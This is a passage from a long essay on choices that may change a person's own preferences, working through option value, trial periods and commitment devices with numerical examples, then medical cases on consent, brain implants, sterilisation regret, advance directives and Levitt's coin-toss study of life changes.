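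She can get a rough idea of p from the share of newcomers who stay. If her other figures are right for women like her, that share is 0.4 + 0.6p, or 82 percent when p is 0.7. A convent that keeps 95 percent of its newcomers isn't necessarily reassuring, because on these figures p would be about 0.92. The convent might instead suit more women than she thinks. She can't tell which explanation is right from the share who stay, so she'd do better to find out whether the women who stayed got what they came for.

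The value of −50 is based on her present preferences. Someone who also gave her later preferences some weight, as Pettigrew does, would count that outcome as less bad. If its value were −35, the trial would be worth 21 − 21p and would never be worse than refusing.

### Designing the way out

The teacher can try to make p smaller, for example by keeping the trial short, but she needs enough time to find out what the convent is like. Suppose that after one month, 40 percent of the women it doesn't suit would have realised this, and 5 percent of those would stay anyway. She would then get out of a bad choice 38 percent of the time. After six months, 90 percent would have realised and 20 percent of them would stay, so she would get out 72 percent of the time. After two years, all would have realised but 60 percent would stay, so she would get out 40 percent of the time. If we keep the cost at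 3, the three trials are worth 2.4, 12.6 and 3. I made these figures up, but a trial can clearly be too long as well as too short.

Keeping a trial short doesn't help when the person's preferences change before the harm becomes apparent. Someone who tries a highly addictive drug may want more within days and see the harm only after years. A short trial also fails when preferences change slowly. The man would learn very little from a month with the AI assistant about a shift that takes five years, and by the time he could see the shift, his trial would no longer be short.

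The convent could also send every newcomer home after three months, so that anyone who wants to come back has to apply. Many people stay in places because leaving takes effort, and under this rule returning takes effort instead. Suppose it reduces p from 0.5 to 0.2, but 15 percent of the women whom the convent would suit never get round to applying. The trial is then worth 0.85 × 24 − 30 × 0.2 − 3 = 11.4, up from 6, so the rule is worth having even though some women miss out on a good life. It won't do much for a woman who has come to want the convent badly, since she'll apply anyway. It also requires a home to go back to, so the teacher shouldn't give up her flat or her job before the trial ends.

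Someone who hasn't lived in the convent could help to judge the result. The teacher might ask her sister to visit after three months and say whether the trial has gone well. The convent hasn't altered her sister's standards, but her sister may want her home to babysit, and may not be able to see what is good about a life she has never lived. Paul's vampires would make that second objection to any human adviser. Someone who has left a convent would understand more, but may be biased against convent life.

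Finally, before she goes, the teacher can write down what she hopes for and what would make her leave, such as missing both children's birthdays. Without a record, she may later remember having cared less about the children than she did. The record also lets her check whether her reasons for staying would have persuaded her earlier self. Her earlier self would have been persuaded to stay if the children visited every month, but not by hearing that she no longer cared about birthdays. She can't write down a warning sign that hasn't occurred to her, though, and nothing makes her take the record seriously later. The man with the assistant could keep a careful note of why he loved the choir and read it five years later with mild amusement.

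### Preferring the longer menu

Economists were studying people who are unsure what they will want well before philosophers began debating the choice to become a vampire. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) describes people who first choose a set of options and later pick one from it. If a woman booking a restaurant for Friday knew what she would feel like eating, a menu with fish and chicken would be worth as much to her as a menu with only the dish she'd choose. Kreps proved that people who strictly prefer the longer menu can be modeled as if they were uncertain about their future tastes.

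Suppose there's an even chance that on Friday she'll value fish at 10 and chicken at 4, and an even chance of the reverse. Either dish alone is worth 7 to her on average. A menu with both is worth 10, because she'll choose whichever she turns out to want. The difference of 3 is an option value like the nurse's, except that the diner is waiting to learn her own tastes.

It's hard to infer what people expect from such choices. Suppose a couple pay for a spare bedroom in case they want a child. They may think they'll probably want one, or that they probably won't but would want one very much if they did. A 50 percent chance that the room will be worth 10 to them justifies the same rent as a 25 percent chance that it will be worth 20. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out that the standard models can't separate tastes from beliefs for this reason. He separates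 them by also looking at how people's choices among menus vary with observable circumstances.

In Kreps's model, an extra option never makes a menu worse, but many people on a diet would rather book a restaurant that doesn't serve cake. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends the model to people who prefer commitment in some circumstances. The teacher is one of them, because she wants to be able to choose between staying and leaving if the convent turns out well, but would prefer now that leaving were her only option if it turns out badly. Having the option to stay in that case makes her worse off by 30p.

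Dekel and colleagues also mention that Kreps later interpreted his model as one of unforeseen contingencies, so it also applies to the childless man who keeps some savings for surprises he can't name.

### Who the option is for

Kreps's diner can let her Friday self judge the meal by whatever tastes it has then, because she doesn't care today whether she'll prefer fish or chicken. The teacher does care whether she'll still love her sister's children. If she stops, the option to leave will be worth nothing to her later self, who won't want to leave, although her earlier self would have badly wanted somebody to use it. So advice to "keep your options open" can mean keeping an option for whoever you become, as the couple with the spare room do, or keeping an escape for the person you are now.

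When people save things for whoever comes later, they may expect too much from uncertainty alone. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, modelled a society that is using up a fixed stock of something, such as oil. At an unknown date, people's preferences will change for good. With probability q they'll value using the oil more, by a fraction α, and otherwise they'll value it less, by a fraction β. On average, the new value will be the old one multiplied by

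Γ = q(1 + α) + (1 − q)(1 − β).

If the value is equally likely to rise by half or fall by half, Γ is 1, and the society should use oil as if preferences would never change. If it is equally likely to rise by half or fall by a fifth, Γ is 1.15, and the society should use less now. Saving more for later generations is justified only if they will care more on average, not just because they might.

Uncertainty made waiting valuable in the nurse's case, but it doesn't here. However much people come to enjoy oil, they'll eventually use all of it, and the best way to spread the remaining barrels over time stays the same. Learning more about their preferences wouldn't change what they did, so it has no option value.

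Keeping something can be better than throwing it away because you can still throw it away later. Suppose a man clearing out his late mother's house finds a box of letters, and keeping it is worth 0 to him today. In ten years, there's an even chance that he'll treasure the letters, which would be worth 20, or find them a burden, which would be worth −20. The average is 0, but he can throw them out if they become a burden, so keeping the box is worth 10, even if he doesn't expect to become more sentimental on average.

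In Beltratti and colleagues' model, if people also value the stock itself, as they might value a forest they walk in, the society stops felling before the trees run out. Uncertainty about later preferences can lead it to leave more or fewer trees standing. It should leave fewer if people are unlikely to come to value the forest more.

Felix Westeren argues in his thesis on climate policy, *Preserving value in the face of climate change* (2025), that people should sometimes put off losing things they don't much value now, because their successors may value them. He recommends keeping things that differ from one another, since losing something matters little if a close substitute survives. Similarly, someone unsure what she'll want at sixty may gain more from keeping up a trade and an old friendship than from adding a second pension.

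One objection is that people get used to what they have, so if nobody keeps the forest, later generations may be perfectly happy without one. Westeren quotes the philosopher Brian Barry, who imagined people contentedly walking on astroturf among plastic trees and thought something horrible would have happened to them. Westeren adds that under repressive governments, many people go on valuing what the government has banned. So preferences don't always adapt, but the forecaster has already told the man with the assistant that his preferences will.

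Westeren also objects to deliberately shaping what future people will want, because it doesn't respect their autonomy. This objection is harder to make when people shape their own future preferences. People who train themselves to like exercise, for example, seldom feel manipulated later. But a company that makes its users want its product is closer to the case he has in mind, even if each user agreed to the trial.

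### Tying yourself to the mast

People can also change their plans without learning anything or acquiring new tastes, as Strotz (1955) explained in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. Suppose a man gives enjoyment a weight of 1 if it comes now, 0.6 if it comes in a year and 0.5 if it comes in two years. He can have a treat worth 10 next year or one worth 14 the year after. Today these count for 6 and 7, so he plans to wait for the larger one. A year later, the smaller treat is available at once and counts for 10, while the larger is still a year off and counts for 8.4, so he takes the smaller one. He still expects to enjoy each treat as much as he did before, but both are now a year closer.

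Strotz proved that someone who keeps reconsidering his plans will stick to them in general only if the weight he gives to the future falls by the same proportion every year. With weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64, for example, someone who prefers a larger, later treat today will still prefer it next year. With other patterns, someone who doesn't foresee the problem becomes a spendthrift. Someone who does foresee it can sensibly either bind himself, by removing the tempting option or arranging a penalty, or choose the best plan among those he will actually follow. Strotz's paper opens with the lines from the *Odyssey* in which Ulysses tells his crew to tie him up, and to tighten the ropes if he begs to be released.

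The teacher can do either. She plans around herself when she uses the sum 21 − 30p, which includes her prediction that she may not leave when she should. If p is 0.8, the trial is worth −3 and she shouldn't start. Or she could make the convent promise to send her home after three months and not take her back for a year, whatever she says. Suppose a year at home would always restore her old preferences if the convent was wrong for her, and would leave her 10 worse off if it was right. The trial would then be worth 21 − 0.4 × 10 = 17. If the year at home didn't restore them, the promise would only postpone the problem by a year, at a loss to her.

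Binding a later self is easier to justify in Strotz's cases than in the teacher's. The economist Shefrin (2025) says that when economists talk about changing preferences, they typically mean that people seem to change their minds, for instance by repeatedly putting things off. A procrastinator usually agrees that the work should get done, just not today, whereas the teacher's later self might disagree with her earlier self for the rest of her life. Strotz said it isn't rational to follow an old plan only because it was once the best one. The later self may ask why a woman who no longer exists in any sense she cares about should get to decide. The earlier self can answer that she is the one being asked to take the risk, which is fair before the trial but less convincing after ten years in the convent.

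### Changing while you wait

Waiting can change a person's preferences too. In *Preference Change* (2023), Strohmaier and Messerli imagine a woman called Anne who would rather travel than have a baby, but who would probably prefer settling down if she had one. Suppose she spends five years travelling while she thinks it over. She may tire of travelling, or she may come to find the idea of living in one place unbearable. Either way, those five years will have shaped the preferences she uses to decide, just as having a baby would have shaped her preferences.

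The nurse can include this in her original calculation, made before the ruling on her qualification. Going now was worth 16 and waiting a year for the ruling was worth 36. Let d be the chance that during the year she gets so attached to Leeds that she no longer wants to go, even if the ruling is favourable. By her present preferences, waiting is worth 36 × (1 − d), so she should wait only if d is below about 0.56. The limit was the same for the risk that the scheme would close, because by those preferences it makes no difference whether the authorities withdraw the offer or she stops wanting it.

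The two risks feel very different afterwards. If the scheme closes, she'll be disappointed. If she has grown attached to Leeds, she'll be glad she waited, and nothing will prompt her to ask whether the year gave her better information or only changed what she wants. One year is unlikely to change her preferences like this, but if the ruling is repeatedly delayed and one year becomes ten, d may be the largest risk she faces.

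## Clinical cases: consent, trials and reversal in medicine

The nurse in Leeds and the teacher in the convent are invented, but doctors treat real people in similar positions. Some brain implants alter a patient's mood and appetite for risk, and sterilisation removes an ability that the patient may later want back. Doctors need consent before such treatments, but the patient may want different things afterwards.

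### What consent requires

Consent to treatment is valid if the patient has capacity (the ability to make the decision), has the relevant information, and decides voluntarily. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, explain how the Mental Capacity Act works in England and Wales. Doctors presume that a patient has capacity. She lacks it only if an impairment of her mind or brain makes her unable to understand, retain or weigh the information, or to communicate a decision. The test applies to one decision at a time, so someone with dementia may be able to accept a painkiller but unable to choose a long-term treatment.

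Doctors in the UK once met their legal duty if they told patients what a respectable body of doctors would have told them. Since a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, they have had to take reasonable care that the patient knows about any material risks and reasonable alternatives.

One justification for requiring consent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, is that patients usually judge their own good better than doctors do and care about it more. This is a good reason to let a patient decide about treatment for her knee, but a weaker one if the treatment will change her values, because she may be no better than her doctor at judging what will be good for her afterwards.

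### Information the patient can't use

*Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine* (Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon, 2023) describes a 55-year-old patient with cancer of the tongue and the floor of the mouth. Surgeons explained in depth how the operation would affect eating, drinking and speaking, and the patient was satisfied with the explanation. They then removed the cancer and rebuilt the mouth with skin and fat from the forearm. For a week afterwards the patient breathed through a tube in the neck and communicated on a whiteboard. Six months later the patient was very low and resentful. The patient agreed that the surgeons had said what to expect, but was unhappy in a way that was hard to put into words.

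Egerton, a philosopher, and Capitelli-McMahon, who works in plastic surgery, think cases like this put doctors in a dilemma. British guidelines tell doctors to check that a patient can use the information to decide. A doctor who accepts that the operation may transform the patient has no way to choose which facts to give, because nobody knows what will matter to the patient afterwards. Treating it as an ordinary operation means judging when the patient knows enough, and no amount of information would be enough. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon expect most doctors to treat it as ordinary, since nobody has given them guidance on doing anything else.

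Patients already consent to experimental drugs whose risks nobody can estimate. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon argue that doctors can at least name those risks, such as an allergic reaction or death, and lack only the probabilities, whereas they can't tell a patient what it would mean for her to become a different sort of person.

William Smith and Dominic Sisti propose an "enhanced consent" process for treatment with psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms. Doctors would warn patients that they may feel they have lost themselves, or may become more spiritual, and would ask whether any of these changes would be difficult for them. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon object that this only adds more description, which can't convey an experience the patient has never had. But patients can answer the doctors' question without knowing what the change would be like. A convinced atheist, for example, can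 say that becoming spiritual would appal her. So enhanced consent may help with a personal transformation even if it does little about an epistemic one.

A blog post published by the BMJ takes a more relaxed view, arguing that consent "has never required individuals to know exactly who they will become", only that they understand the clinical information and weigh it freely. That seems right about the law. Consent gives the doctor permission, and a patient can validly permit something she will hate. But the doctor can still wrongly assume that a patient who has signed the form needs no more help, which is the mistake that worries Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon.

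How much their dilemma matters also depends on the alternative. Without surgery, the patient with mouth cancer would probably have faced a painful death, so not knowing what life afterwards would be like could hardly have changed the decision. The dilemma matters more for their 22-year-old patient, who had a crooked nose successfully straightened and regretted it six months later. In one set of social media ratings they cite, 77 percent of people who had a nose operation said it was worth it, compared with 93 percent of those who had a tummy tuck.

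Smith and Sisti also argue that psychotherapy can change people, yet nobody doubts that patients can consent to it. Villiger (2024) notes that psychotherapy works slowly, whereas psilocybin may change someone in a single session. A psychotherapy patient can stop after any appointment, so in effect she consents again every week. This protects her less as the therapy goes on, because by the fiftieth week the earlier sessions have helped shape the preferences behind her consent.

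### A choice made with the current off

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease and some other conditions. Surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain and connect them to a stimulator under the skin of the chest. The current eases movement problems and, in some patients, also affects mood.

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man who became manic three years after doctors began stimulating his brain to treat Parkinson's disease. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts. A mood stabiliser didn't help, and he was no longer competent to make his own decisions. When the doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood became normal and his insight returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he couldn't leave his bed. They found no setting that kept him mentally competent and also controlled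 his Parkinson's symptoms.

The patient could live in a nursing home, lucid and severely disabled, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and do most everyday things. After a thorough ethical evaluation, the doctors relied on what he said without stimulation, when they considered him competent. He chose the ward, and they had him legally committed to a psychiatric hospital, as he wished.

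This man was in a better position than most people who face a transformative choice, because he had already lived both ways. He may not have remembered his mania accurately, but he wasn't guessing about an unknown life as Paul's would-be vampires are. The doctors also asked the right self, in the sense that he had capacity in only one of the two states. But he was bedridden when he answered, and a person in that state may give too much weight to getting out of it, much as a person in severe pain may agree to anything that stops the pain.

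His choice also removed his power to reconsider. With the current on, he could ask to go back to the nursing home, but nobody would have to treat the request as competent. His doctors could in principle switch the stimulator off once a year and ask him again, but he would then spend some time immobile and fully aware of what he had given up, and he might not thank them for it. If they never ask, the decision he made while bedridden stands for the rest of his life.

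Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) describe a Parkinson's patient whose range of usable stimulation settings shrank as the disease progressed. At lower settings he could barely move, and at higher ones he lost his inhibitions. A patient may therefore consent to the original operation when a good setting exists and find years later that there isn't one.

### What "reversible" means

Doctors often prefer deep brain stimulation to surgery that destroys brain tissue because stimulation is reversible. The philosopher Jonathan Pugh examined that reversibility in *No Going Back?* (2019), and Meier and D'Sa cite him for distinguishing the effects of the current from the state of the brain. Switching the stimulator off removes most of the effects, but it doesn't return the tissue to its original state. The electrodes leave scars, and years of stimulation may alter connections between neurons.

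Whether the treatment is reversible therefore depends on what the patient wants to undo. Switching off the current usually ends its influence on her mood within hours, but removing the hardware takes another operation. The scarring in her brain is permanent, and switching off the stimulator did not clear the Dutch patient's debts. Meier and D'Sa add that a patient will remember what happened while the current was on, so she can never return entirely to an earlier state of mind.

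Turning off deep brain stimulation doesn't always return a patient's mood to normal. *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* reports a patient with no personal or family history of bipolar disorder who became manic and psychotic, and stayed that way long after doctors stopped the current. Stopping treatment can also be dangerous. In *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 publications on removing neural implants and found reports of Parkinson's patients who nearly died in severe crises after removal.

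The same review mentions a woman whose stimulator did nothing for her obsessive-compulsive disorder but made her much happier. Her doctors could have switched it off, but she no longer wanted that and asked them to leave it on, which makes this a case of unwillingness to return. The doctors had to decide whether to count her happiness as a benefit, though the treatment had failed at its purpose.

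Meier and D'Sa think that when a patient with a stimulator faces another medical decision, doctors should offer to ask her twice, once with the current on and once with it off. In their invented example, Ruth has bowel cancer and a stimulator that controls her Parkinson's symptoms but lowers her mood. She has capacity in both states, but with the current on she refuses a difficult operation that might prolong her life, and with it off she feels able to cope with the operation.

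They list five ways to settle the conflict. Doctors could follow the answer Ruth gives in her usual state, her latest answer or her earliest. They could record her reasons in each state, read them back to her in the other and ask her to reconsider. Or they could change the treatments on offer until she gives the same answer in both states. Each has drawbacks. Ruth's usual state may not last, and her latest answer may come from a state she is rarely in. Following her earliest answer conflicts with English law, which doesn't let an earlier decision bind a patient who still has capacity. Reading the reasons back seems the most promising, but she will always hear them with the current either on or off, so she can't compare the two states from a neutral one.

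The double check is still worth doing. If Ruth gives the same answer both times, it probably doesn't depend on the stimulation, and she can rely on it much as emigrants can rely on a judgement shared by those who stayed and those who came home. If her answers differ, she learns that her decision depends on her mood, which a single consultation would not have shown. Ruth can usually get her old preferences back in an afternoon, whereas the teacher leaving the convent had to hope that a year at home would restore hers.

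### The woman who tried to buy her implant

Rita Leggett, an Australian, had had severe epilepsy since she was three. In 2010, when she was forty-nine, she joined a trial of an implant made by NeuroVista. The Miami Herald's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life* tells her story, based on a 2023 case report. The implant recorded electrical activity from the surface of her brain without stimulating it. Software that had learned her patterns warned her through a handheld device when a seizure was likely, so that she could take a drug in time. She had been having about three seizures a month, and she had none during the two years of the trial.

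In *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the fifteen people who received the implant. Leggett is quoted as "Patient 6". The device seemed alien to her at first, but she later said that "it became me" and that with it she had found herself. She slept better, worried less, trusted her own decisions, and could bake and shower safely.

Then NeuroVista ran out of money. The implant's battery would last only three years, and the company wanted it out. Leggett tried to buy it, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage. She was the last person in the trial to give hers up. Her seizures came back, and she mourned the device as a missing part of herself, still feeling its absence at sixty-two.

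By a surgeon's standards, the reversal was successful. The device came out, and Leggett again had uncontrolled epilepsy. But before the trial she had never known life without it, and two years of living without fear had changed her in a way no operation could undo. When she joined the trial, she could have understood that the device might be removed, but she had no way of knowing how much she would mind.

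Marcello Ienca, who co-wrote the case report, thinks that if an implant has become part of someone, doctors should never remove it without that person's consent except for medical reasons. That principle would protect people like Leggett from a company that wants its property back. It would have helped her only so much, because she also needed someone to keep the implant working, and it couldn't predict seizures with a flat battery and no company to maintain it. A trial could arrange for maintenance before the first operation, for instance by setting aside money for participants who want to keep their devices if the company fails.

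Patient 3 in the same trial had nearly the opposite experience. She had always pretended that her epilepsy didn't exist. The device beeped constantly and showed red, which made her feel sick all the time and different from everyone else, and she became very depressed. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that doctors may be justified in refusing such implants to people who already struggle to reconcile their illness with their picture of themselves. Refusing would have spared Patient 3, but Leggett had also suffered great anguish over her epilepsy, so a cautious doctor might have turned her away too.

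The Dutch case shows that a competent person can choose to become incompetent, and Leggett's shows that taking a device away doesn't always return its owner to where she began. But single cases like these give almost no idea how often such things happen. Doctors publish cases because they are striking, and Gilbert and colleagues warn that their own findings don't generalise. One of their six patients felt that the device had become her. Even if they had picked the six at random, the true share of patients who feel this way could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.5 and 64 percent. Of the 100 publications that Vooijs and colleagues reviewed, 83 discussed medical complications and only seven discussed identity, which may mean that changes in identity are rare or that few researchers asked about them.

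The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, addressed such devices in September 2026. Its statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, covers systems that combine AI with technology for monitoring or influencing the brain. It focuses on what lies behind the device, including data, models, cloud services and companies' business practices, and largely leaves concerns such as autonomy and mental integrity to earlier reports. The group notes that these systems could use continuous feedback to adapt to users and shape how users think, though many of these abilities are still unevenly developed.

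This bears on consent, though the statement is mainly about governance. A patient who consents before surgery agrees to a device as it works that day. If the software then adapts to her while she adapts to it, after a few years she will be living with something nobody described to her. Doctors could ask for her consent again at intervals, but Leggett's case suggests this isn't enough. Leggett was sure she wanted to continue, but the decision belonged to a company with no money. Only rules that bind the company could have helped her.

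### Regret after sterilisation

Sterilisation has been common for decades, so researchers have been able to follow thousands of people who chose it. The largest American study is the Collaborative Review of Sterilization (CREST). *Poststerilization Regret* (Hillis et al., 1999) analysed 11,232 women in CREST who had their fallopian tubes closed between 1978 and 1987, at ages 18 to 44. Interviewers asked them about regret for up to 14 years afterwards.

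Among women who were 30 or younger when they were sterilised, the estimated chance of expressing regret within 14 years was 20.3 percent, compared with 5.9 percent among women over 30. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups, the younger women were still about 1.9 times as likely to express regret. Regret was also less common the longer a woman had waited after her youngest child was born, falling from 16.2 percent for a gap of two to three years to 8.3 percent for eight years or more. It was lower still, at 6.3 percent, among women who had never given birth, although doctors are often especially reluctant to sterilise them.

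Surgeons can sometimes rejoin the tubes, but the operation is expensive and often fails to restore fertility. In a later CREST analysis, Schmidt and colleagues (2000) estimated that 14.3 percent of the women asked for information about reversal within 14 years and 1.1 percent had the operation. Counting reversals would therefore badly underestimate how many women had wanted to go back.

A one in five chance of regret gives a woman of twenty-five who is considering sterilisation good reason to ask what might cause it, such as a new partner who wants children. But some women regret a decision that was sensible when they made it, for instance because a child later died, so 20.3 percent is not the chance that sterilisation would be a mistake.

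The low rate of regret among older women doesn't show that 94 percent of them chose well either. Suppose two women are sterilised at thirty-five. One never wanted another child. The other would have loved a third, but she throws herself into her work and her two sons, and by forty-five she can't imagine having had a baby at thirty-six. Neither expresses regret. The interviews detect regret only in women whose preferences haven't adapted to the life they got. Interviewing women whom doctors turned away wouldn't settle this, because many of those who went on to have another child would also be glad of how things turned out, as Deborah would.

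Illness raises the same problem. Villiger cites work by Havi Carel and colleagues showing that people with paraplegia, kidney failure or cancer consistently rate their own wellbeing higher than healthy people predict theirs would be if they had those conditions. Healthy people may be bad at imagining illness, or patients may come to judge their lives by different standards. We can't determine from the ratings alone how much each contributes to the gap.

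### Thirty days' notice

In the United States, federal rules issued in 1978 restrict sterilisations paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. A woman must be at least 21 and must sign a standard consent form between 30 and 180 days before the operation. If she gives birth early or needs emergency abdominal surgery, the minimum wait falls to 72 hours. Women with private insurance face no such federal rule.

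The government had good reasons for it. Publicly funded clinics had sterilised many poor women, often Black, Latina or Native American, without proper consent. In 1973 a clinic in Alabama sterilised two sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, who were 14 and 12. Their mother, who couldn't read, had signed the form with an X.

Many women want to be sterilised just after giving birth, while they are already in hospital. If a woman signed the consent form too late to meet the waiting rule, or nobody can find the form, she goes home without the operation. Thurman and Janecek (2010) followed women who had asked to be sterilised after a birth and hadn't been. Within a year, 46.7 percent were pregnant again, compared with 22.3 percent of women who had never asked. The waiting rule was only one of the reasons these operations didn't happen. Borrero and colleagues (2013) estimated with a model that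 a better policy could prevent about 29,000 unintended pregnancies a year. That number depends on their assumptions, but the rule almost certainly does some harm.

As with the nurse's ruling, waiting helps only if it gives the chooser new information or changes what she can do. A month does help a woman who is under pressure, because it is harder to get a signature from someone who can take the form home and show it to her sister than from someone in labour. So the rule protects voluntariness. It offers little protection against regret, because a woman who regrets the operation at thirty-five after meeting a new partner could not have learned about him during a 30-day wait at twenty-five. A conversation early in pregnancy, with the right to waive the rest of the wait, would keep most of the protection and burden women much less.

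### Binding a later self

Some psychiatric patients want to make treatment decisions that they can't reverse when they become ill. Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder knows that when she becomes manic she stops sleeping, spends her savings and insists that she has never felt better. While well, she writes a Ulysses contract in which she tells her psychiatrist to admit her to hospital at the first signs, even if she objects. Dutch law has allowed for such documents since 2008.

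Gergel and colleagues (2021) analysed written comments from 565 people with bipolar disorder who answered a British survey. Of these, 82 percent endorsed self-binding directives, in which people ask in advance to be treated during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. Most of those who endorsed them gave as their main reason that their thinking became distorted when they were ill. The respondents had volunteered, so supporters may be overrepresented.

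There is much less evidence about what happens to people who sign. Researchers have tested weaker arrangements, in which patients record what they want in a crisis but nobody has to follow their wishes. In a trial of 160 patients in England, Henderson and colleagues (2004) found that doctors compulsorily admitted or treated 13 percent of those with a joint crisis plan and 27 percent of those without. Thornicroft and colleagues (2013) tested the same idea with 569 patients and found hardly any difference, 18 percent against 20. In a French trial of 394 patients, who could write their directives with help from a former psychiatric patient, Tinland and colleagues (2022) found 27 percent against 40. Writing plans therefore sometimes reduces coercion, but none of these trials shows whether patients are better off when doctors hold them to a plan they are resisting.

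If researchers study self-binding contracts for mania, patients' later verdicts will be better evidence than such verdicts usually are. A woman who recovers from mania gets back roughly the preferences she had when she signed, so she can say whether the psychiatrist did what she wanted. Parfit's Russian, who expects to lose his youthful ideals as he ages, will never be in that position. The difficulty is deciding when the contract should take effect. English law lets a patient with capacity overrule her earlier decisions, but a person entering a manic episode may not lose capacity until after she has emptied her bank account. A contract that takes effect earlier will sometimes bind a woman who has simply changed her mind.

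### Margo

Dementia is harder, because the earlier self doesn't come back. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described. She enjoyed mystery novels, though she seemed to skip around in them at random. She loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, and she struck the student as one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin asked readers to suppose that Margo, while she was still fully competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. In his example, she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

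Dworkin thought Margo's doctors should respect her advance directive. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life as a whole a good one. Margo still has experiential interests, but he thought she could no longer form opinions about her life as a whole, so her earlier opinions still applied.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that this is a poor basis for letting a happy woman die. She argued that people who sign such documents often know little about dementia and can't revise them once they learn what it is like. Many also care less than Dworkin supposed about giving their lives a fitting shape. She also suggested that the woman may no longer be the person who signed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly compares enforcing a document after severe personal transformation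 to binding someone to another person's preferences. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska added in 1999 that many people with Alzheimer's still hold values, such as wanting to be useful to others, long after they lose track of their life story. If Margo is one of them, her interests go beyond having pleasant experiences, and Dworkin's reason for deferring to the document no longer applies.

Dresser's point about ignorance is strong against only some documents. If Margo refused treatment because she expected dementia to be miserable, she was wrong about the facts, and her doctors have good reason to give her the antibiotics. But if she wrote that she didn't want to end her life unable to recognise her children, however cheerful she was, then knowing in advance that she would enjoy her sandwiches and novels wouldn't have changed her mind. Anyone who signs such a document should therefore write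 down their reasons as well as the instruction, so that those who apply it can tell whether the reasons still hold.

A Dutch case shows what happens when the wording of an advance request is unclear. A woman of seventy-four with advanced Alzheimer's had made a written request for euthanasia, to be carried out when she thought the time was right. In the nursing home she sometimes said she wanted to die and sometimes that it was too soon. She could no longer judge when the time was right, so the doctor and her family had to decide. In 2016 the doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. During the procedure she tried to get up, and her family held her while the doctor gave the fatal injection. A court acquitted the doctor, and in 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court confirmed that doctors may act on a written request from someone with advanced dementia.

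## Experiments on life changes and reversible choices

Doctors can follow people for years after sterilisation, but they can't find out how happy those people would have been without it. Chance can help answer this question. Thousands of people have tossed a coin over whether to leave a job or a partner, and some of them followed the result.

### Heads you quit

In 2013 the economist Steven Levitt opened a website for people who couldn't make up their minds. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) analyses 22,511 tosses from the following year. Visitors chose a question, such as "Should I quit my job", said how likely they were to make the change, and tossed a simulated coin. Heads meant making the change within two months, and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least that long. Levitt emailed them surveys after two months and six months. About 30 percent had named a friend or relative,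 whom he also surveyed.

After two months, people who got heads were 25 percentage points more likely to have made the change than people who got tails. For decisions that outside raters considered important, such as quitting a job, moving or having a child, the difference was 11 points at both two and six months.

Six months after an important decision, people who had made the change were about a point happier than people who hadn't. (Levitt describes the scale as having seven points in one place and ten in another, but some average answers are above 7, so it must have had ten.) This is weak evidence that the change made them happier, because people who quit may have had better offers than people who stayed. But the coin landed at random, so people who got heads and people who got tails should on average have had equally good offers and equally bad bosses. Levitt therefore compared everyone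 who got heads with everyone who got tails, whether or not they obeyed the coin, and divided the difference in happiness by the difference in how often they made the change. For important decisions at six months, this is 0.24 ÷ 0.112, so making the change raised happiness by a little over 2 points. The estimate at two months was about half a point, with a margin of error so wide that the true effect could have been zero.

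Dividing by a small number magnifies errors. The method assumes that the coin affected happiness only through what people did. If some people were hoping for heads, and disappointment left the tails group 0.1 points less happy on average whatever they chose to do, that alone would add 0.9 points to the estimated effect. The estimate for quitting a job is 5.2 points, which is hard to believe of any decision on a ten-point scale.

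The result also comes from an unusual group. Most volunteers came through *Freakonomics* and its social media, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. All of them were finding a decision difficult and were willing to consult a coin. Even among them, the estimate applies only to the one in nine whose important decision the coin changed, so it is not evidence about how divorce would affect a happily married man.

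Finally, Levitt had to rely on what people told him. Those who followed the coin were more likely to answer his surveys, and he estimates that this accounts for 25 to 30 percent of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions at six months. To check for exaggeration, he used reports from the volunteers' friends, who saw about the same difference in happiness between people who had changed and people who hadn't as the volunteers reported. So the volunteers probably weren't overstating their happiness to Levitt, unless they were also overstating it to their friends.

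### Were the undecided too cautious?

Levitt thinks people may be too cautious about big changes. In a press release, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), he advised anyone who can't decide to choose the change. He reasons that people torn between two options should end up equally happy with either, so if the ones who change end up happier, people in their position must have been undervaluing change.

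This doesn't quite follow when people can wait. Suppose there is a 56 percent chance that the nurse's emigration scheme will close during the year. Going now and waiting for the ruling are then both worth 16. If a hundred nurses in her position tossed a coin to decide, those who went would soon average 16, while those who waited would still be in Leeds at 0. A survey during that year would find the emigrants happier, though nobody had chosen badly, because the benefits of waiting come later. The theory of option value therefore predicts some of the gap that Levitt treats as evidence of a mistake.

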